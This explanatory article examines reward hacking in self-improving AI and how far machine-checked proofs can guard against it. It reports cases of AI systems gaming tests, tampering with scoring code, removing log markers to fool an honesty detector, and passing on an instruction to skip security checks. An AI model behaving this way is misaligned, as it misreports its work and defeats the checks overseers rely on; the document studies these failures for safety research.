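# Reward hacking in self-improving AI: what formal proofs can and cannot guarantee

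## Reward hacking, self-improvement and formal proof: the basic ideas

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers use to train or select it, without doing the task that the measure stands for. It matters more when a system helps improve itself, because a similar measure then determines which changes to the system are kept. Some researchers have therefore proposed keeping a change only if it comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof. Understanding how much this would guarantee requires a few ideas from machine learning and logic, most of which can be illustrated with a very small program.

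GenProg is a program that repairs faulty software by mutating it and breeding from the variants that pass the most tests. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs ran GenProg on a buggy sorting program, with tests that measured whether the output was in order. The "repaired" program returned an empty list every time, which passed the tests because an empty list has no numbers out of order.

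An intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not anyone has written it down. In the sorting example, the programmer wanted a routine that returns the same numbers in order. A specification is the written criterion the designers hold a system to, such as a test suite, a reward function, a sentence of instructions or a formula. The sorting tests were a specification, and the empty-list program fully met it. The tests correctly checked that the output was in order, but nobody had written down that it must contain the same numbers as the input.

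### Gaming, hacking and tampering

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the specification while missing the intended goal. The definition comes from *Specification gaming* by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), who had by then collected around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm learned to flip the red block over, which raises the bottom face without stacking the blocks. A better specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face and the red block to line up with the blue one, but it is easy to leave out one of these conditions.

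The flaw can also be in the environment rather than the reward. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the simulator's physics allowed it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, some of it welcome. It distinguishes systems that game a training signal from systems that break constraints the designers thought the environment imposed.

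Reward hacking is a narrower term than specification gaming. It applies when a system games the reward, score or test result it is being optimised for. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) draws a similar distinction. The Lego arm is an example because a reward shaped its behaviour, and so is GenProg, which evolved programs by selecting them on test scores. A contractor who fulfils the letter of a contract with useless work is gaming a specification but not reward hacking, because nobody has trained the contractor on a reward. Everyday usage is looser. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the term to any cheating on its tasks, though it notes that a model receives no reward for its score in an evaluation. Cheating in an evaluation is evidence of what earned reward during training.

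Reward tampering means changing the process that produces the reward, as opposed to exploiting a flaw in what the reward measures. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two forms. An agent may alter the reward function, for instance by editing the program that computes it, or it may corrupt the information about the world that the program receives. Lehman and colleagues describe an early case that comes close. In that experiment, a program's score depended on how well its output matched the target output, which was stored in text files. One of the evolving programs deleted the files. The scoring function then had nothing to compare against, so it gave perfect scores to that program and all the others, even though they were broken. The empty-list program, by contrast, passed its tests without tampering with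 them.

Researchers disagree about where to draw this boundary. Everitt and colleagues exclude the gaming of a reward function from their definition of tampering. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They argue that a reward function could in principle penalise every form of tampering whose effects show up in the state of the environment, so failing to do so is another flaw in what it measures. That is a fair point, but the distinction is still worth keeping because a more careful measure doesn't help if the system can overwrite the scorer.

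METR found that OpenAI's o3 model sometimes exploited loopholes in a task and sometimes modified the scoring code. After one such plan, METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" every time, so misunderstanding does not explain all of this behavior. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026) tested frontier models in eight settings, some unrelated to coding, and all of the models gamed specifications. However, the rates vary widely. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from December 2026, average cheating rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

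### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Designers can seldom write down the whole of what they want as a reward, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Skalse and colleagues asked when this can make things worse, and their answer begins with a definition. A policy is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Write P(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, and T(π) for its average true reward, the one that captures what the designers want. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

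P(π) < P(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

A pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable on a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. If no two policies in the set allow this, the rewards are unhackable, and an agent that increases its expected proxy reward by switching between these policies never lowers its expected true reward.

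Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose the proxy gives 1 for a clean attic and 0 for the other rooms. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 but lowers the true reward from 2 to 1, so the pair is hackable. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is safe. Any switch that increases this proxy cleans at least one more of those two rooms and gives up at most the kitchen, so the true reward can't fall.

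That safety depends on the robot either always or never cleaning each room, and it disappears once the robot may act at random. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, on half of all days, its proxy reward rises to 0.5 and its true reward falls to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this holds in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, meaning those that may randomise, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same value, or if both rank all policies in exactly the same order. Neither case is much use to a designer who wants a simpler proxy, because a trivial proxy offers no guidance and one that ranks every policy correctly simplifies nothing that matters.

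The proof is simplest for policies that may depend on the past. Assume that the two rewards are unhackable and that neither is trivial. Take a policy that is best under both rewards and a policy that is worst under both, and let an agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the value of this mixture under each reward takes every value between the minimum and the maximum. Any other policy π therefore has the same proxy value as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same true value as the mixture at some λ = β. If α and β differed, the mixture halfway between them would score higher than π on one reward and lower on the other, which would make the rewards hackable. So α equals β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way. A geometric argument extends the result to policies that depend only on the present state. It also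 shows that the theorem still holds if the set contains only policies whose proxy reward is within some small margin of the best, so discarding bad policies does not help.

Finite sets of policies are an exception. If at least two policies in such a set lead to different behaviour, every reward function has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. One can be found by gradually changing the original reward into one that ranks some pair of policies the opposite way. Two policies must tie before they can swap places in the ranking, and the reward at the point of the tie treats them as equal without reversing the order of any pair. The cleaning robot with its yes-or-no choices has only eight policies, which is why a proxy that ignores the kitchen could work.

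Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts two rewards as hackable even if training is unlikely to reach any of the policies that make them so, which means a hackable proxy may not lead to hacking in practice. They recommend limiting the set of possible policies, limiting the optimisation, or not optimising a reward at all. One way to limit the policies a system can end up with is to use a procedure that rejects certain changes to it.

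### The improvement loop

Self-improvement means that a system proposes changes to its own code, weights or tools, or builds its successor, the version that results from an accepted change. In each cycle, the system proposes a change, and a procedure called the gate accepts or rejects it. If the change is accepted, the new version replaces the old one before the next cycle. The gate may be a benchmark, a human reviewer or a proof checker. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds a first step, in which the system diagnoses its weaknesses.

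Several parts of a present-day AI agent can change in this way. The central part is a language model, whose weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The agent also has prompts, which are standing instructions in ordinary language, as well as stored memories, tools such as a program for running code, and workflow code that connects these parts. Editing a text file is enough to change a prompt, but changing the weights requires a training run.

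Pu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that keeps submitting untested patches. The agent might rewrite its own prompt to require tests before submitting, leaving its weights unchanged. It might instead revise the rule that selects its training examples, so that later versions learn from more corrected mistakes. Or it might revise how it comes up with such rules, searching over several candidates instead of making a single adjustment. All three are self-improvement, but Pu and colleagues reserve "recursive self-improvement" for systems that revise the method of improvement itself and use the revised method in later rounds.

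The agent in these examples tests each change against fixed criteria, so it is in the same position as the programmer with the sorting tests. The agent accepts any change that meets the criteria, whatever else the change does. Over many rounds this can lead to drift, in which true performance declines while the measured score rises.

A gate is sound if it never accepts a change that lacks the property it checks for, and complete if it never rejects a change that has that property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete, but neither is useful. The appeal of a proof gate is soundness, because it accepts a change only with a machine-checked proof of a stated property.

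### What a machine-checked proof is

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, in a form that a computer can check. The specification must be written in the language of logic, and is then called a formal specification. A formal specification for sorting requires that, for every list L, the program's output is in ascending order and is a permutation of L, meaning that it contains the same numbers, each the same number of times. The second condition rules out a program that returns an empty list for every input, because the empty list is a permutation only of itself. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) uses these two conditions in its worked example, and *Djinnlang* (2026), which presents a programming language built around specifications, begins its sorting example by defining a permutation.

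A simple sorting program returns an empty list unchanged. It sorts any other list by setting aside the first number, sorting the rest and inserting the first number at its proper place. We can prove the program correct by induction on the length of the list. An empty list comes back empty, which satisfies both conditions. Now suppose the program is correct for every list of length n. Given a list of length n + 1, it sets aside the first number and sorts the remaining n, which by assumption come back in order with nothing missing. Inserting the first number at its proper place preserves the order and restores the only missing number. The program is therefore correct for lists of every length.

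A proof assistant such as Lean is software in which people or other programs write arguments like this one in complete detail. A small checker at its core confirms that each step follows from earlier steps by one of a fixed set of inference rules. Checking is mechanical, even when finding the proof took great ingenuity. Nobody needs to trust the person or program that found the proof, since a proof with a bad step fails the check. This makes proof an attractive way to vet changes that an AI system proposes, because the system can supply a proof with each change and the check does not depend on the system's honesty.

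Testing offers much less than the induction above, which covers every possible list in a few lines. A test checks the program's result on one input, and there are about 10⁹⁶ different lists of ten 32-bit integers, so any test suite covers only a tiny fraction of them. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) cites the Shellshock vulnerability, which went undiscovered for 25 years in the Bash shell of the Unix operating system.

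A formal proof covers only the property in the specification. Bursuc and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. One task was to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order, and it required a number to appear in the output exactly when it appears in the input and occurs once in the output. An empty output meets the second condition because no number appears in it, which makes both sides of the "exactly when" false for every number. A model wrote a program that returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification, and Lean accepted the proof. The researchers inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and judged roughly 9% of the specifications too weak.

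They also had to guard against behavior closer to tampering. A model that can edit the specification can replace its conditions with "true", which every program satisfies, so they barred the models from changing it. They also screened for commands that make the checker accept a claim without proof.

The trusted base of a proof is everything that must be correct for the proof's conclusion to be true of the running system: the specification, the mathematical model of the machine, the proof checker, the runtime and the hardware. A proof about effects outside the computer, such as what a cleaning robot does to a kitchen, also needs a world model, a mathematical description of the environment.

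## How reward hacking changes when a system improves itself

When GenProg produced its empty-list sorting program, the researchers could discard the program, and GenProg itself was unaffected. A self-improving system repairs its own program, so a flawed change that passes the gate becomes part of the version that does the next round of work. This makes reward hacking harder to contain. Many rounds of selection create many chances for a change to score well for the wrong reason. The system may also be able to alter the gate, and an accepted flaw can shape later proposals.

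### Selection over many rounds

In a single round, a shortcut can pass the gate only if that round's proposal happens to be one. Over many rounds, the chance of meeting one grows. Suppose each proposal cheats with probability p, independently of the others, and the gate catches none of the cheats. The chance that at least one of n proposals cheats is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker is 0.8%. At that rate, a loop of 100 proposals has about a 55% chance of containing at least one cheat. This is only an illustration, since Gray Swan measured the rate on test scenarios and a real gate would catch some cheats. But measured rates can be too low. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts a model as cheating when it leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. Its automated monitor may miss some cases, so it treats its figures as lower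 bounds.

A shortcut is also hard to replace once it ranks first. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was writing a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a machine can run. A search program called AIDE kept a tree of candidate versions and ranked them by how many visible tests they passed. One candidate was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. For another, Codex had run the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. AIDE selected the lookup table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. After that, a genuine compiler could have taken the lead only by passing more than 97% of the visible tests.

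The compiler is one of 30 programming tasks in SpecBench, which range from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each cover one feature. The hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires to work together, and each task has a reference program that passes both sets. Zhao and colleagues measure reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates.

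Every model tested could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the gap tended to grow with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 percentage points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size. But the fit is loose (R² = 0.21), and some small tasks were hard while some large ones split easily into parts.

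Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table, and most of this gap has other causes. More often, an agent wrote each feature separately and never made the features work together. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping records couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. One could reasonably call that a lack of skill, but a gate that relied on the visible tests would accept both the broken database and the lookup table.

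Writing better tests, an obvious remedy, had mixed results on SpecBench. When Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, the gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler rose by 25 points. They also examined a 186,000-line C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed an established suite of more than 900 test programs. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, and nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs that a C compiler should reject. The established suite contained only valid programs, so, like the sorting tests, it left out part of the task.

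It is less clear whether stronger AI makes the problem better or worse. The blogger Beren argued in August 2026 that reward hacking is a problem of misspecified reward, so more powerful optimisation will keep finding new flaws faster than people can patch them. Zhao and colleagues found that models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, though never zero. These views are compatible if capability and search have different effects. A more capable model can more often write a real compiler, so it has less need of a shortcut, while a longer search gives any model more chances to find one.

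An earlier study, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, supports the second half of this explanation. Agents rewrote 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then measured whether the kernels sped up the training of a whole model. The success rate on the isolated measure was 26.4 points higher than on the real one after 10 steps of optimisation, and 57.8 points higher after 100. When the researchers had the agent review its history for signs of hacking each time its score improved, the hacking rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on kernels but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second set of tasks.

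In all of these experiments, the agent improved another program without changing itself. They therefore show the effect of selection over many rounds, which is only part of self-improvement. Drift can also occur when the measure is a model's own judgement. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues (2026) in which model-written code reviews became more favourable while the quality of the code declined.

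### When the system can reach its own gate

Eurisko, a program written more than forty years ago by Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, is the classic example of a system that interfered with its own scoring. It searched for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and games, guided by heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if an operation has often been useful, try generalising it". Eurisko stored each heuristic as a record with named slots. One slot held a number for the heuristic's worth, up to about 1,000, and others held details such as who or what had created it. Because heuristics were records like any others, Eurisko could apply them to one another to try to improve its own methods.

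Eurisko was good at finding loopholes. In 1981 it won a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design fleets of spaceships under hundreds of pages of rules. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew members and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did not affect the ship's ability to fight. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program had found unforeseen loopholes and little that would apply to real naval design. The loopholes were useful because the aim was to win the tournament, but the same kind of search could also turn up loopholes in Eurisko itself.

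One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a worth of nearly 999. Lenat and his colleagues couldn't at first see why it was rated so highly. They eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so it got credit for other heuristics' work. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, described H59 as having in effect learned how to cheat. By the definition of Everitt and colleagues, this was tampering, because H59 corrupted the information from which Eurisko calculated worth.

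Lenat found this kind of behaviour particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they would also have had access to any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. During an experiment that Lenat called ill-advised, Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Luckily, that heuristic was one of the first Eurisko chose to delete.

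Protecting the gate from modification also prevents the system from improving it. Many later designers have accepted this limitation. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. Its name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite is worthwhile. The newer system replaces the proof with scores on coding benchmarks. It keeps an archive of agents, selects some as parents, has each parent modify itself, and tests the results. The archive can retain agents other than the current best, because a mediocre agent may have better descendants. The agents can change their own code, but not the procedure that maintains the archive and chooses the parents.

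The best agents' benchmark scores more than doubled over the main experiments, but the fixed procedure did not rule out tampering. In a separate experiment, the researchers tried to stop agents from claiming to have used tools that they hadn't used, and scored them with a detector that relied on special markers in the agents' logs. Some agents removed the markers, so the detector found nothing and their scores improved without any improvement in honesty. They didn't need to change the scoring function, because their own code produced the logs it examined. Protecting a scoring function therefore requires protecting its inputs too. H59 exploited a similar weakness when it left the calculation of worth alone and changed the record of who had discovered what.

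### Flaws that pass to successors

A flawed change can keep doing damage after its cause is gone. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno (2026) on a system in which a meta-agent rewrites both a task agent and its own method of rewriting. The researchers planted tasks in the system's benchmark that involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which no outside authority has vouched for. Software normally refuses such certificates because an impostor could have made them. To get through the tasks, the meta-agent added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary, unrelated tasks, and they kept doing so even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

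In principle, later proposals could have removed the instruction. How likely a system is to repair a flaw depends partly on which version of the program it starts from. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that must check permission before acting, for instance before opening a file or publishing someone's data. They took 42 programs that had become faulty and had the model try to repair each one twice, starting once from the faulty version and once from the correct original. The tests, the feedback and the rule for accepting a change were the same. After six generations, 14 of the 42 attempts that started from the faulty version still ended with an unsafe program, compared with one of the 42 that started from the original.

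The size of the effect depended on the model. Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point, while much of the difference between starting points came from Qwen3 Coder. Stronger models generally left fewer failures. An inherited flaw is therefore not always permanent, but it can make repair less likely even after tests have revealed it.

An evaluation's scores can also remain in use after the evaluation stops being valid. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a program that asks a server for permission before every protected action. To save time, an edited version stores the answer and asks again only when the version number on the user's digital pass changes. This version passes every test. Later, the service begins to let people delegate their permissions, and a delegated permission can lapse without changing the version number. The edited program then keeps acting on expired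 permission. The original is slower but still correct, because it asks every time.

They introduced changes of this kind after four generations of editing. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although all of them had passed every earlier test. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended instead to fail to do work that they were permitted to do. Those edited by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct, as did all the original programs. The editors had been asked to make the programs use fewer resources, and they did so by relying on an assumption that no test covered, which is not cheating in the usual sense.

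In a further experiment with 48 lineages of programs, Zhang and colleagues used existing software for evolving code, including the archive functions of the Darwin Gödel Machine. When the loop ranked programs by their old scores, it retained unsafe programs in 22 of the 48 lineages, even though the archive in each of those 22 already contained a correct one. When they retested the archive and updated the scores, the loop selected a correct program in all 48. But on separate tests that combined events in new ways, 3 of the 48 programs selected with updated scores were unsafe, compared with 25 of those selected with old scores.

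Even an up-to-date gate needs a fallback for when it rejects every version. A common policy is to keep the current version unless a better one passes. If the current version and all the proposed replacements fail, this policy leaves a program running that the tests have just shown to be unsafe. That happened in 14 of the cases Zhang and colleagues examined with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Returning to the original program restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current version never did. However, an old version is a good fallback only if it passes the current tests, because a change in the rules can invalidate it too.

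The programs still improved under these precautions. In the main experiment, lines that were fully tested at every generation, or that returned to an older version only after retesting it, ended with fully correct programs. They also cut the cost of running the service by more than 43% on average, not counting the tests. The experiments were small and controlled, with correct starting programs and rules that people had written in advance. The models editing the programs did not change, so an accepted flaw could affect the code they worked on but not their own judgement.

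### A lineage in which hacking declined

Selection over many rounds doesn't always increase reward hacking. The best evidence for this comes from *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Weco AI, which also developed AIDE and SpecBench. The paper describes AIDE², a system that rewrites a research agent, which is a program that uses a language model to improve other code. AIDE² kept the same language model and changed only the code around it, which controls how the agent searches, what it remembers and which solution it submits.

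Each task had a public score, which the agent could see while it worked, and a private score, calculated on data it couldn't see. AIDE² graded an agent by the average private score of the solutions it submitted, and replaced the current version only if a rewrite got a higher grade. Over eight days it tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final version also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four benchmarks not used in the selection, so the improvement wasn't confined to the grade.

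Srikanth and colleagues then tested for reward hacking on GPU kernels, which were not among the tasks used for selection. Each agent tried to make kernels run faster in isolation, and the researchers inserted the resulting kernels into programs that train neural networks, giving 38 pairings of a kernel with a training program. They counted a pairing as hacked if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but lost over half of that speed-up or crashed in training.

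| Agent | Share of pairings hacked | Approximate number out of 38 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original version | 55% | 21 |
| Version accepted at step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final version, accepted at step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Engineers' agent | 39% | 15 |

The hacking rate fell by 23 points even though the loop never measured hacking, which is a counterexample to the idea that hacking must increase with each accepted change. The comparison with the engineers' agent is much weaker, because it depends on about three pairings and could easily be chance. The final version still hacked nearly a third of the pairings. These rates come from a single lineage, so they don't show how often such a decline would occur.

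It is also unclear why this happened. The final version includes an instruction to prefer solutions that generalise, with a reminder that hidden data will decide the model's score. That is a plausible cause, but Srikanth and colleagues did not test which rewrites were responsible. They ruled out one candidate, a rule that penalises suspiciously high scores, because replaying past runs with the rule in place never changed which solution the agent chose.

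The private grade may also have helped. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private grade had beaten the current version on the public score, so a gate using the public score would have accepted them. Some may have scored low by chance because the private test is noisy, and not all of them necessarily involved hacking. The search that chose the lookup-table compiler had no such check, since it ranked candidates by visible tests alone. To test whether the private grade helped, researchers could rerun AIDE² with the public score as its gate and compare the hacking rates of the resulting agents.

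AIDE² also had some influence over the private evaluation. On one task, one failed test case made the scoring script crash on all the others, and one of the accepted rewrites included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation and did not exploit it, which is encouraging. But the patch changed how the score was produced, and a harmful change might have been possible in the same way.

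Another reason the result may not apply to systems that fully improve themselves is that the engineers' agent wrote all the proposals in the main run, using a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting. Each accepted version became the code to edit in the next round, but it did not become the editor. In a later test, Srikanth and colleagues made the version accepted at step 47 the editor and compared it with the engineers' agent, giving each three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were almost equal, at 0.780 and 0.782, and the runs varied too much to show which editor was better. The test compared only grades, not hacking, so it is unknown whether the decline would continue if accepted versions wrote the proposals themselves.

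## The Gödel machine: accepting a change only with a proof

AIDE² and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep a change because the new version scored well. A proof gate asks for evidence of another kind, and the argument for it has three premises:

1. A score reflects only a sample of a system's behaviour, and a system can earn a good score without doing the task.
2. A proof covers every case that its specification covers.
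3. Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a simple checker can judge the work of a far more capable proposer.

The conclusion is that a self-improving system should accept only the changes that come with a proof.

AIDE selected a lookup table over a genuine compiler, which bears out the worry about scores. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gave another reason not to rely on them, which applies even when nothing games the score. The best test of a system that must perform well over its whole life would be to run it for its whole life, but testing one candidate this way would leave the system no time to try another. A proof about a candidate's long-run performance could replace that test.

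The claim about coverage is true, but a good deal depends on the word "specification", as Lean's acceptance of an empty-list program showed.

Proofs, like factors, are easier to check than to find. Someone who tries the primes in order needs 23 divisions to find a factor of 8,051 and so show that it is not prime. Anyone can then check the answer with one multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8,051. But a proof checker settles only whether the theorem follows from the axioms. People still have to judge whether the theorem is the right one, and a highly capable proposer may be better than they are at finding gaps in it.

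Accepting only proved changes also means rejecting good changes that nobody can prove are good. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that any rule of this kind misses infinitely many real improvements.

### Proof as a fitness function

Adam Chlipala, a computer scientist who works on formal verification, argued in 2026 that proofs could make self-improvement faster as well as safer. An evolutionary search needs a fitness function to determine which variants survive. Natural selection can take an animal's lifetime to evaluate one variant's fitness. Tests are quicker but can miss a serious flaw, while a proof is quick to check and covers every situation in the specification.

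Chlipala's main example is CryptOpt, a program that searches for fast cryptographic code. It builds on Fiat Cryptography, a compiler with a machine-checked proof that its output computes the right mathematical functions. All the major web browsers use code from this compiler. CryptOpt makes small changes to low-level code, such as reordering instructions, then times each variant on real hardware and keeps the fastest. A checker establishes that this variant computes the same function as the original. Chlipala and his collaborators also verified the checker, so a bug in the search can't get a wrong program accepted. Some of the resulting programs set speed records. Chlipala suggests that a language model could propose the variants instead, since nobody would need to trust it.

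CryptOpt is good evidence that a proof gate can work, but its task is unusually well suited to one. The original program is a complete specification, because a faster version should compute exactly the same function. An improved agent is usually supposed to behave differently from the old one, so its designers can't use the old version as the specification. CryptOpt also relies on a score, since it uses timing to choose among the programs proved correct. That is fine when speed is what people want. If the score stood for something harder to measure, such as good judgement, a system could still game it with changes that passed the proof check.

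Chlipala acknowledges that proving the wrong property can leave people worse off by giving them false confidence, and that nobody yet knows how to specify safety for powerful AI agents. He is optimistic that researchers will work this out.

One way to do without the score is to make improvement itself the theorem. The Gödel machine does this.

### How a Gödel machine works

Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA, named the machine after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal statement can refer to itself. The machine's software has two parts, which share one computer. The solver, which can be any ordinary learning program, works on the task. The proof searcher looks for a rewrite of the software and a proof that the rewrite is worthwhile.

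A rewrite may replace any of the Gödel machine's software, including the proof searcher. Lenat had to either let Eurisko interfere with its safeguards or put some code beyond its reach. A Gödel machine can change its own gate, but only after a proof that the change is worthwhile has passed the existing gate.

The proof searcher begins with axioms, which are statements that it may use without proof. Besides standard mathematics, they describe:

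- the hardware, including how each instruction changes the contents of memory;
- the environment, including whatever the designers know about how it responds to the machine's outputs;
- the initial state of the machine, including its own code;
- the utility function, a formula for what the machine should maximise, with the rewards and costs that enter into it.

The environment axioms may be probabilistic, so the designers don't need to know exactly what will happen. A program can also contain its own description without paradox, since it can include a routine that prints the whole program.

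In the typical case, utility is the total reward that the machine can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env].

The symbols s and Env stand for the present states of the machine and its environment, r(t) is the reward at the present time step, and T is the last step of the machine's life. E[… | s, Env] is the expected value given those states, with each possible future weighted by its probability.

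The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs. These programs can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions, which add an axiom, apply a rule of inference to earlier theorems, or record part of the machine's memory as a fact. None of the instructions can add an invalid step, so a finished proof needs no further checking. The programs can also propose a rewrite.

For each proposed rewrite, the searcher needs a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

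u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 1, Env(t₁)) > u(s(t₁) with switchbit = 0, Env(t₁)).

The switchbit is a single bit of memory that determines whether the machine runs the rewrite (1) or keeps its present software (0). The theorem therefore means that at time t₁ the machine can expect more utility from switching than from keeping its present software. The time t₁ is slightly in the future because checking and switching take time.

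Once the searcher has proved a target theorem, a short routine checks whether enough time remains before t₁. If not, the search continues. Otherwise the routine sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and hands control to the rewrite. The rewrite can change everything in memory except the parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs from the environment.

### A switch decision in numbers

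A machine that keeps its present software also keeps searching for rewrites, so a rewrite has to do more than beat the current solver. Suppose a machine has 1,000 steps left and its solver earns 1 unit of reward per step. The searcher has found rewrite A, which takes 100 steps to install. The machine earns nothing during installation and 1.5 units per step afterward. Rewrite A also deletes the proof searcher, so the machine can't change again. Switching now would earn 900 × 1.5 = 1,350 units, compared with 1,000 if the machine never changes.

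But suppose the axioms imply that 200 more steps of searching will, with probability q, turn up rewrite B. It takes as long to install as A but earns 2 units per step. If B doesn't turn up, the machine will install A at that point. The machine earns 200 units while it waits, and after the installation it has 700 steps left. Waiting is therefore worth

200 + 1,400q + 1,050(1 − q) = 1,250 + 350q.

This is more than 1,350 if q is above 2/7 (about 29%). At q = 50%, waiting is worth 1,425, so the target theorem for A is false and the machine keeps searching. At q = 20%, waiting is worth 1,320, and the machine will switch if it proves in time that switching is better.

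The proof only has to show that q is below 2/7, not find its exact value. Schmidhuber gives the example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of a subroutine. It may be easy to prove that the time saved over a long life outweighs the short time needed for the change, whatever the total utility is. But if the axioms give too little information about q, the machine may be unable to prove anything about A, and it will keep searching even if A is the best choice.

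### The global optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem extends this reasoning to every switch. Once the machine has proved the target theorem for a rewrite, starting that rewrite has higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to produce another. This follows because the right-hand side of the target theorem already includes the value of everything the searcher might later find. If waiting were at least as good, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it.

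The theorem requires a utility function that the designers can write in the formal language, and axioms that are consistent, meaning they don't imply a contradiction. The machine could prove anything from inconsistent axioms, including that the worst rewrite is the best. For the result to hold for a real machine, the axioms must also be true. If the axioms put A's installation time at 100 steps but it actually took 400, the machine could prove that switching was worth 1,350 units and then earn only 900, less than it would have earned by doing nothing.

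A rewrite is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular proof searcher would otherwise go on to do, so a better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will find any rewrite.

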